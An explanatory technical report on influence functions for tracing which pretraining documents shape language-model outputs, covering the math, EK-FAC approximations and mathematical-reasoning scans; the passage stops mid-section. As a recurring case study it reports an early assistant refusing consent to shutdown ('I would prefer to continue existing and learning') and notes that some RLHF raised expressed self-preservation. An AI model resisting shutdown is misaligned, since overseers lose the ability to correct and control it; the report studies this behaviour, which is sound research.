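# Influence-function evidence on the pretraining documents behind AI assistants' reasoning and self-descriptions

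## What the studies ask and how an assistant is trained

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would differ if its training data had contained one more or one fewer item. The method comes from 1970s robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, to find the passages of training text that made a particular answer more likely.

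One such answer came from an early assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and that it was time to shut the assistant down, which required its consent. The assistant withheld consent, saying in its reply, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning". In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the training text that influenced this reply, using models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

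The same reply could have several different origins. The model might have copied a passage, such as a line of dialogue from a novel. It might have been imitating a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains talk of self-preservation this way, since the internet is full of dialogue in which characters, nearly all of them human, refer to themselves. The reply might also draw on many texts about death, illness or thinking machines, none of them close to it in wording. Or it might come mostly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with the original training text mattering little.

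Reasoning raises a similar question. When a model works out (7 − 4) × 7 step by step, it could be retrieving a calculation from its training data, or it could have learned a procedure that also works for other numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines this question in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters.

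Influence functions can help distinguish copying from generalisation. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the work by Grosse and colleagues, explains the reasoning. If a model splices together passages from its training set, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as the output. If they share only a theme with the output, the model has probably acquired something more abstract. This comparison cannot show whether later training played a role, because both studies searched only the text from the first stage of training.

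### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model operates on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has a probability of 0.01.

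Over hundreds of tokens such products become tiny, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log p(completion | prompt) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

For the three-token answer, the log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. A value closer to zero means a more likely answer. Adding 1 to the log-probability multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the training text.

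In pretraining, developers run this procedure over an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and code. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines two model families whose pretraining ran from hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a question from an answer or a user from a machine. A base model given a question may well continue with another question, since questions on the web often come in lists. It can also produce something like an assistant's reply if the prompt looks like the beginning of a conversation with an assistant.

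Fine-tuning is the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict the next token, but from example conversations in which an assistant answers well. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses the annotators' comparisons without the second network. As Šekrst points out, nobody inspects the model's internal states at any point in this process. An annotator comparing two statements about shutdown, for example, judges only the text.

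Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the complete training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an assistant whose developers published everything that went into it. Its pretraining set holds about 3.1 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as its fine-tuning data, which come to 1.7 million documents and 1.6 billion tokens. These proportions don't measure how much each stage shapes the assistant's behavior. Fine-tuning comes last, and its example conversations show the role the assistant will play. Developers also select the fine-tuning data deliberately, whereas nobody can say why a particular sentence is in a web-scale corpus. Šekrst uses this contrast to trace where models' statements about themselves come from.

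### Documents, queries and retraining

Both studies cut pretraining text into pieces of 512 tokens, somewhat less than a printed page. This report calls each piece a "document", as Ruis and colleagues do, though Grosse and colleagues call it a "sequence". Ruis and colleagues chose this length because longer pieces usually span several topics, which makes them hard to interpret.

A query is a prompt together with a fixed completion, such as the request for consent to shutdown followed by the exact reply. Fixing the completion replaces the vague question of why the assistant resists shutdown with one that can be answered numerically, which is which documents raised the log-probability of these particular sentences. But a refusal worded differently is a different query, and different documents could have influenced it.

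The ideal experiment would remove one document from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how much the log-probability of the completion changes. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call this change the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the training set contained one more copy of the document. In the approximation that influence functions use, adding and removing a document have equal and opposite effects, so the choice between the two questions does not affect the ranking.

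Nobody can run this experiment on a large model for more than a handful of documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open 32-billion-parameter model, records about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of fine-tuning. At $2 per hour for each H100 chip, the total is $2.75 million. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, and one such run for each document would cost nearly $14 trillion.

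Retraining once per document would not be enough, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order. Two runs on identical data therefore produce slightly different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of one document. The remedy is to repeat the comparison many times and average the results. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 small, a very small language model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained the model once on the full data and 50 times with one example missing, a different one each time. Measuring the effects of 50 examples therefore took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

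Leaving out one document at a time is also conceptually limited because it can miss the effects of groups, which Sindlinger and colleagues mention among the approach's known weaknesses. Suppose that a thousand stories about frightened robots together taught a model to plead for its life. Removing any one of them might change almost nothing, because 999 remain. A small leave-one-out effect is therefore compatible with a large effect of the whole group.

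Influence functions avoid retraining by working from a single finished model. They estimate how adding an extra copy of a document to the training data would shift the model's parameters, and how that shift would change the log-probability of the completion. The next section explains the calculation and why its result can differ from the result of retraining.

### Resemblance, influence and the stage responsible

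Even when a document resembles an output, separate evidence is needed to show that the document caused the output, and further evidence to show that the behaviour comes from pretraining. These claims are easy to confuse.

Resemblance takes the least computation to establish. The OLMoTrace system finds stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, and it searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds because the text is already in a sorted index. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open documents containing the same words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these matches as causes of the answer, since the model might have produced the same sentence without any particular one of the matching documents.

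Influence measures how much a training passage changes the probability of an output, and even in simple cases an influential passage may not resemble the output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared ways of finding the training passages behind factual answers from a model of 8 billion parameters. A classical keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while their own method, which is related to the influence functions in the two main studies, was better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer. They checked this by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring the change in that probability. Some of the effective passages never stated the fact, but strengthened the model's associations with common names or with the kind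 of answer that a question calls for. The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as the models grew, and extrapolating from this, it may be smaller in today's systems.

A high influence score also doesn't show which feature of a document produced it. Sindlinger and colleagues observe that the score may come from something that often occurs alongside the property of interest. A story about a lonely computer might raise the probability of the shutdown reply because of the story's theme, or because it contains dialogue, polite refusals, or sentences that begin with "I would prefer". Reading the top documents can suggest explanations, but choosing between them takes a further experiment.

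Determining whether pretraining or fine-tuning is responsible for a behaviour requires looking at the whole course of training. In an invented example, a base model continues the shutdown request with a refusal 5 times in 100. Fine-tuning could raise that figure to 60 or cut it to zero. A scan of the base model would return the same list of influential documents in both cases, because it doesn't cover the fine-tuning data. Grosse and colleagues say explicitly that their results help explain why a response is in the model's "initial repertoire" when fine-tuning begins, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

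Fine-tuning may strengthen such replies. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* cites experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of RLHF made assistants more inclined to express a desire for self-preservation. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of why assistants behave as they do, human-like behaviour is the default outcome of training, and developers do not have to instil it. The two positions are compatible, since pretraining could supply the character and fine-tuning could make it more or less prominent. To measure each stage's contribution, researchers need models that differ in only one stage, such as two models fine-tuned differently from the same base model.

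### The models in the two studies

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their study in August 2023. They examined four base models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For the largest model, they found that the text influential for the shutdown reply was thematically related to it, and much of that text was science fiction. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. Ruis and colleagues, at University College London and the AI company Cohere, published a study of two versions of Cohere's Command R in November 2024. They compared 40 reasoning queries with 40 factual ones for each model and found that the documents influential for reasoning often demonstrate a procedure.

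These models were far weaker than the assistants of 2026. Ruis and colleagues could use only the types of problem that a model solved at least 80 per cent of the time. These were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple linear equations, all chosen to avoid fractions. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days.

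The difference matters because influence patterns change with model size. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential documents for the shutdown query shared little with it beyond scattered words such as "continue" and "existing". Thematic connections appeared only in larger models. Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied even to the somewhat larger assistant that had written the replies.

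## How an influence score is calculated for a large language model

The calculation first estimates how an extra copy of a document in the training data would change the model's parameters, then how that change would affect the log-probability of the completion. Grosse and colleagues give the full derivation, and Ruis and colleagues later used the same method.

### From one extra document to a score

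Suppose that the training set holds N documents, z₁ to z_N, and write θ for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on document i, summed over its tokens. Call the parameters at the minimum θ*. Now add a document z to the objective with a small weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

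At ε = 0, nothing changes. Setting ε to 1/N adds one copy of the document, weighted the same as any other, and setting it to −1/N removes an existing copy. Statisticians call θ*(ε) the response function because it describes how the best parameters respond to the weight.

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero. For every small ε, therefore:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

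When ε changes, θ*(ε) has to move so that this equation stays true. According to the implicit function theorem, the minimum moves smoothly as long as the loss curves upwards in every direction around θ*, and differentiating the equation with respect to ε gives the rate at which it moves. At ε = 0, the result is:

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves.

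An example with one parameter, θ, shows why the Hessian appears as an inverse. Suppose the original loss is 5θ², which has a curvature of 10 and a minimum at 0. Adding a document whose loss has a slope of −1, with a weight of 0.1, changes the objective to 5θ² − 0.1θ and moves the minimum to 0.01. If the original loss were ½θ², with a curvature of 1, the same document would move the minimum to 0.1. This shift is ten times as large because the loss on the rest of the training data rises more slowly as θ moves away from 0.

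The chain rule completes the derivation. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Its rate of change is the slope of f in each parameter, multiplied by the rate at which that parameter moves, summed over all parameters:

df/dε = ∇f(θ*)ᵀ · dθ*/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The query gradient, ∇f, shows which parameter changes make the completion more likely. The negative document gradient, −∇L, shows which changes make the document more likely, and training on the document pushes the parameters in that direction. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, converts this push into a parameter change, which is large in directions that barely affect how well the model predicts the other documents and small in directions that affect it a lot. A document gets a high score if the parameter change it causes also makes the completion more likely.

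Multiplying the result by 1/N gives the estimated effect of one extra copy. Scores are in nats, the unit of log-probability under the natural logarithm, so a score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole completion by e. Scores in large models are usually much lower. One query Grosse and colleagues used is a reply in which an assistant rejects a proposed trade between its helpfulness and its harmlessness. The top document for this reply in the 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.126, which corresponds to a 13 per cent rise in the reply's probability. They also plotted the highest scores for eight queries on that model, and no document reached 1. A completion of several sentences contains far more than 1 nat of information, so they infer that many documents contributed to each of these completions.

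Grosse and colleagues rank documents with a formula that omits the factor 1/N. The factor is the same for every document, so omitting it doesn't change the order, but they need it to interpret a score as the effect of one copy of a document.

### Why the classical derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network. Such a network has so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. The loss can be flat between those settings, and a Hessian with zero curvature in any direction has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation and avoid overfitting. The gradient at that point isn't zero, so the derivation's starting equation is false, and the loss may also curve downwards in some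 directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their internal activations, concludes that the classical formula is undefined for such networks and restates the derivation in an appendix.

The practical symptom was that influence scores often failed to predict the outcome of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the cause. They moved from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate by changing one assumption at a time, and measured how much the network's outputs changed with each step. This gave them five sources of disagreement:

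- The warm-start gap arises because an influence estimate describes a movement away from the trained parameters, while retraining begins from the original starting point and may end at a different minimum.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, a constant added to the curvature, which holds the parameters near their trained values.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. Retraining then also includes the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the missing document.
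- The linearisation error comes from extending a straight line from ε = 0, although the true response may bend.
- The solver error comes from approximating the inverse of a matrix that is too large to invert.

Bae and colleagues measured these five quantities for models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. All five were small in logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. In the neural networks, most of the disagreement came from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. The non-convergence gap, which comes from unfinished training, was the largest of the five in the two-layer language model. This matters for large language models because their developers don't train them to convergence either.

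"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concludes that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of a quantity it calls the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than of the result of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF starts from θˢ, the parameters at which training actually stopped, whether or not they are a minimum of the loss. It replaces the classical objective with a new one:

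θˢ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term ε L(z, θ) is unchanged and rewards a better fit to the added document. The term with the damping λ penalises the distance between the new parameters and the trained ones.

Dᵢ, the Bregman divergence, penalises changes in the model's outputs on document i. If yˢ stands for the old outputs and y for the new ones, its definition is:

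D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

The divergence is the change in the loss minus the change predicted from the slope at the old outputs. It is zero when the outputs haven't changed, and it is never negative for the usual loss functions because they are convex in the outputs, meaning that they curve upwards or stay straight. With a squared-error loss, the divergence is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs, so it doesn't depend on the correct answer.

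For a language model, minimising the divergence is likewise equivalent to training it on its own predictions instead of the actual text. If the trained model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.1 at some position, those probabilities become the target, whichever word the document contains. The trained parameters θˢ reproduce these targets perfectly, so they are a minimum of the new objective at ε = 0, even if training stopped early. This gives the derivation a valid starting point again.

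The PBRF thus describes a local adjustment, in which the parameters shift to fit one document better while staying close to their original values and leaving the model's other predictions nearly unchanged. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled training examples. For five image classifiers, they found Pearson correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 between influence estimates and the PBRF, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship. The correlations between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

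Repeating the earlier derivation with the new objective gives the damped formula that Grosse and colleagues apply to language models:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the average of JᵀH_yJ over the training data. The matrix J describes how each output of the network changes with each parameter, and H_y is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) shows that the full Hessian equals G plus a remainder that comes from the curvature of the network itself. Replacing the full Hessian with G leaves out this remainder, which can be negative. G has no negative curvature, and adding λI, where I is the identity matrix, raises the curvature by λ in every direction. The curvature of the sum is therefore positive in every direction, so the inverse exists.

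The damped formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF with respect to ε, as *Steering by Influence* also states. It gives only an estimate when researchers use it to predict the effect of adding a whole extra copy of a document, or when they approximate G.

Using G means treating the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, so the formula can't represent learning in which several weight matrices have to change together. Grosse and colleagues mention induction heads, which are circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document mattered because it helped form such a circuit early in training, its influence score would probably not show this. The parameters θˢ are also those at the end of pretraining, so the formula describes a change to the base model and leaves out fine-tuning.

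### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 19 and 1. Adding damping of 1 gives damped curvatures of 20 and 2, or diag(20, 2) in matrix notation. The gradient of the query's log-probability is (2, 1), so raising either parameter makes the completion more likely, and the first has twice the effect of the second.

Training on document A pushes the parameters in the direction (4, 0), and training on document B pushes them in the direction (0, 3). The simplest way to compare the documents is to take the dot product of each direction with the query gradient. The influence score is the same dot product, taken after dividing each component of the direction by the damped curvature.

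| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the push | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Dot product with the query gradient | 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 8 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Movement after dividing by the curvature | (0.2, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| Influence score, before the factor 1/N | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |

The dot product ranks A first, but the influence score ranks B first. Document A has the larger gradient, but on a parameter that can't change much without worsening the model's fit to the rest of the training data. B's gradient is on a parameter with little curvature, which can change much more before that fit worsens.

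The dot product also has its own justification, because if training takes one small step on a document, the log-probability of the completion changes by the step size times the dot product. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that adds up these changes over the course of training, using saved copies of the model. Using only the last copy and assuming a constant step size reduces this method to comparing raw gradients at the final parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues think there are reasons to believe that this is a better choice than it sounds. It leaves out the effect of all the other documents, which keep pulling the parameters back as training continues.

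Damping also affects the ranking. With λ = 100 instead of 1, the damped curvature would be 119 and 101. Document A would score 8/119, or about 0.067, and document B 3/101, or about 0.030, so A would rank first again. The order changes at λ = 9.8. Heavy damping makes the damped curvature nearly equal in every direction, so the ranking approaches that of the dot product. Two studies that use different values of λ can therefore rank the same documents differently.

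### K-FAC and EK-FAC

In the example, the curvature matrix is diagonal, so inverting it takes two divisions. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and no computer could store it, let alone invert it.

Earlier studies avoided building the matrix by using an iterative method called LiSSA, which starts with the query gradient and refines it until the result approaches the gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate result often takes thousands of steps. The procedure must be repeated for every query.

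Grosse and colleagues instead approximate the matrix in a form that takes less computation to invert. Their approximation is based on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for training networks. K-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, so the matrix splits into one block per layer and each block can be inverted separately. It then simplifies each block.

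Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. It has 4 million weights, and its block of the curvature matrix has 4 million squared, or 16 trillion, entries. The gradient for each weight, however, is the product of two numbers: the activation that enters the weight, and a backward signal that describes how the log-probability would change if the layer's output changed. K-FAC assumes that activations and backward signals are statistically independent. The block then becomes the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices:

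G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A holds the averages of products of pairs of activations, and S holds the same averages for the backward signals. A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In this layer, A has 1 million entries and S has 16 million, so 17 million numbers replace 16 trillion. Only the two small matrices need inverting, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses.

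The input for these averages is real text, but the backward signals are computed using next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. This sampling makes the average of the squared gradients equal to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Using the real next tokens would produce a different matrix.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose, for one weight, the activation and the backward signal are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the other half. The gradient is 4 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, so the average squared gradient is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 2, by the average squared signal, also 2, and gets 4, because it doesn't account for the two being large on the same tokens.

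EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, partly fixes this. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions in parameter space that don't interact with each other, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared length of sampled gradients' projections onto that eigenvector. For the single weight above, this gives the correct value of 8. The layer with 4 million weights has 4 million eigenvalues, few enough to store individually.

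The correction is especially useful for language models because a layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a document. For a document of 512 tokens, the curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. Real text lies in between. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar may behave more like the independent case, while directions related to a document's topic stay correlated over long stretches. They compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then fit the eigenvalues to gradients summed over the whole document.

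However, EK-FAC changes only the eigenvalues of A ⊗ S and keeps its eigenvectors. Hong and colleagues point out that it therefore can't recover the true directions of high and low curvature if they differ from those of A ⊗ S.

In this form, damping simply adds λ to every eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. In the example above, the eigenvalues 19 and 1 have a mean of 10, so this rule gives a damping of 1. Under the rule, even a direction with zero measured curvature counts as only 11 times as easy to move along as one with average curvature.

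The calculation covers only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately and contain most of the parameters. It treats the embeddings and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Earlier work had located factual knowledge in the MLP layers, but the restriction probably misses influence that passes through attention. If a document mainly affected which earlier words the model draws information from, its score may be too low.

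For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, EK-FAC has to store 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split A and S into two blocks each and ignored the connections between the blocks. When they tested this approximation on the 810-million-parameter model, it slightly reduced agreement with full EK-FAC.

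### Scoring many documents at once

Grosse and colleagues multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature once and reuse the result for every document. Multiplying each document's gradient by the inverse curvature instead would require a separate, computationally demanding multiplication for every document. In the two-parameter example, the query gradient (2, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.5). Each document's score is then the dot product of its gradient with (0.1, 0.5), which gives 0.4 for A and 1.5 for B, as before.

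With EK-FAC, this multiplication takes little compute, and the rest goes to calculating the document gradients. Each gradient requires running the model on the document and then propagating the loss backwards through the network, as in training. Doing this for the entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive implementation would repeat it for every query. Scoring only documents that share keywords with the query reduces the computation, but biases the results towards similar wording.

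Query batching avoids recomputing each document's gradient for every query, without filtering. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the program computes it once, takes its dot product with many stored query gradients, and discards it. However, each query gradient is as large as the set of parameters it covers, so only a handful would fit in memory.

Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients. The query gradient for a layer is a matrix of the same shape as the layer's weights, and they approximate it by the product of two thin matrices that share a dimension of 32, which is called a rank-32 approximation. For the layer with 4 million weights, this takes 32 × (1,000 + 4,000) = 160,000 numbers, 25 times fewer. Compression can be expected to work on raw gradients because their rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the query, and typical queries are short. Multiplying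 by the inverse curvature removes this limit on rank, but the result was still compressible. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed gradients were almost the same as scores from the full ones. Compression lets hundreds of queries share a single pass over the documents.

### Splitting a score by layer and token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, the score of a document is a sum of separate contributions, one from each layer. The document's gradient is in turn a sum over its tokens, so the score splits further:

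influence of z on f ≈ Σ_layers Σ_tokens (query gradient)ᵀ (G_layer + λI)⁻¹ (push from that token)

If a document had two tokens, one pushing the parameters of the worked example by (4, 0) and the other by (0, 3), the first would contribute 0.4 to the document's score and the second 1.5, for a total of 1.9. Grosse and colleagues use the layer contributions to see which parts of the network an influence involves, and the token contributions to colour the passages that matter most.

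The approximation gives the split by layer directly, but the split by token needs careful interpretation. Each token's contribution depends on activations, which carry information from all earlier tokens, and on backward signals, which carry information from all later ones. A model could also gather information about a sentence at its full stop, which would then be highlighted even if another word was responsible. The colouring is also shifted by one place. If "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the highlighted word is "President", where the prediction takes place. Grosse and colleagues learned very little from the signs of individual tokens, so the colouring is more reliable for sentences than for words.

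A more direct method estimates what would happen if one token were erased. It treats the token's role as an input separately from its role as the word to be predicted. For the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the simple method highlighted the word "of" in the top document, while the new method identified "water" as the most influential input and "hydrogen" as the most influential prediction. For the shutdown reply, the new method highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink" in a story about a man dying of thirst, where the simple method had highlighted words such as "he" and "well".

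Splitting influence by token also helps filter the results. Documents whose influence came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so Grosse and colleagues measured how concentrated each document's influence was. They divided the square root of the sum of squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if a single token carries all the influence and about 0.04 if 512 tokens share it equally. They marked documents above 2/3 as spurious and generally showed the top documents below that threshold. If tokens share the influence equally, a document needs at least three of them to pass, because two give 0.71 and three give 0.58. Grosse and colleagues don't know whether the excluded documents reflect real influence or errors in the calculation. The published examples are thus a selection from the highest-scoring documents, and the others were left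 out partly because they were hard to interpret.

### How closely the scores match the PBRF

Each of these approximations could distort the scores, so Grosse and colleagues compared the results with the PBRF, which they computed by minimising its objective for a given document instead of using the formula.

On small networks, influence estimates can match the PBRF closely. The researchers tested this on two datasets of numerical measurements and three of images, using a 20-layer convolutional network for one image dataset and simple networks for the rest. For each of ten random test examples, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples on its loss and calculated the correlation between these estimates and the PBRF. They then ran a similar test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including the shutdown reply and a plan for producing paperclips. The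 reference values in this test were less certain because the PBRF objective is difficult to minimise for a large model, so the researchers approximated the minimum with many training steps.

In every test, EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did, and EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA. EK-FAC was also far faster than the iterative LiSSA over ten measurements, even counting the time needed to fit the curvature. Correcting for curvature therefore improves the influence estimates, at least if the PBRF is the target.

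The top-ranked documents also suggest that EK-FAC estimates influence better than the dot product. Grosse and colleagues scored 100,000 documents for the completion "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". Of the top 50 documents under EK-FAC, 36 contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 under the dot product. For the shutdown reply, the top document under the dot product was the transcript of a craft tutorial. Under EK-FAC, it was a talk about the 300 Spartans that shares the phrase "as long as possible" with the reply. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, since a document can be influential without resembling the query, but it's hard to see why a craft tutorial would influence a reply about shutdown.

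The tests support EK-FAC as an approximation to the PBRF. They don't show that adding a document and retraining the model would have the predicted effect, and Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. The largest model tested had 810 million parameters. The most interesting results come from a model 64 times as large, for which Grosse and colleagues had to simplify the curvature estimate further.

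### Later estimators

Much of the later work tries to reduce the compute needed for document gradients. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), a paper on how to pay the providers of training data, introduces LoGra, a method that projects each gradient onto a much smaller space. Grosse and colleagues had doubted that gradients could be shrunk to a few dimensions, because the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important. In tests that measured the effect of changing the training data, however, LoGra was about as accurate as methods that need more compute.

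TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also uses projection. It stores the shortened gradients of all candidate passages in an index, estimates the curvature in a single pass over the data, and compares every query with every passage, with no keyword filter. Chang and colleagues used it with a pretraining set of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. New queries can reuse the stored gradients, whereas query batching has to compute the document gradients again.

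Hong and colleagues found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. This wasn't guaranteed, because the influence formula rests on assumptions that neural networks violate. Most of the error came from K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. Whether these results hold for transformers with billions of parameters is an open question. A method called ASTRA starts from EK-FAC and improves the result with iterative steps. It is more accurate than EK-FAC and needs fewer steps than a purely iterative method.

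The Bayesian influence function does not use the Hessian. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes sampling many parameter settings near the trained model, using gradient steps with added noise. If the settings that make a document more likely also tend to make the completion more likely, the document has a positive influence. Because there is no matrix to invert, flat directions in the loss are not an obstacle, and the method works with models of billions of parameters. It also avoids the initial computation needed to fit the curvature, which makes it attractive for scoring a few documents, but it is harder to use for large scans. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues give 50 million tokens as the scale the method can handle, about a hundredth of the text in a scan of 10 million documents of 512 tokens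 each.

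## Influence scans of mathematical reasoning

Ruis and colleagues tested whether a model answers mathematical questions by retrieving the answers or by applying procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a kind of calculation. The two explanations predict different influence rankings. If the model retrieves answers, a few documents containing the answer to a question should strongly influence its response to that question and hardly affect its responses to others. If it applies a procedure, many documents should each contribute a little, and a document that helps with one slope calculation should help with the rest.

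### The queries and the scan

The 40 reasoning queries for the 7-billion-parameter model were 20 two-step arithmetic problems and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The 35-billion-parameter model received the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Every prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the completion was the model's own worked solution.

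The scores are calculated for the log-probability of the whole solution, including any faulty steps. In one slope query, the smaller model reduces 19/−19 to 1/−1, then writes that it will multiply by −1 to reverse the direction of the line, but still gives −1 as the result. The final answer is right, although the last step makes no sense.

The 40 factual queries ask, for example, which mountain is the tallest in the world. Ruis and colleagues chose them so that each model answered half correctly. The questions for the larger model were more obscure, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. Each model also received 20 control queries, in which the prompt already contains the answer. Half of these resemble the factual queries and half the reasoning queries. One control states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope.

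Both models had the same pretraining data. The researchers took six documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, with roughly the same mix of sources as the full data. They scored each of these documents for all 100 queries, using document gradients from the base models and query gradients from fine-tuned versions, which follow instructions better.

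Completions differ in length and predictability, so the raw scores aren't comparable between queries. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the information in the completion, −log p, measured in nats. A score of 0.1 for a completion with 20 nats becomes 0.005 per nat. They also divided each score by the length of the document's gradient and ranked the documents again before reading the top ones or counting their sources. Earlier work had found that dividing by gradient length reduces noise.

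### Documents that affect many queries at once

For each query, the scan produces a list of 5 million scores. Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists for every pair of queries. A high correlation means that the same documents raise and lower the probability of both completions.

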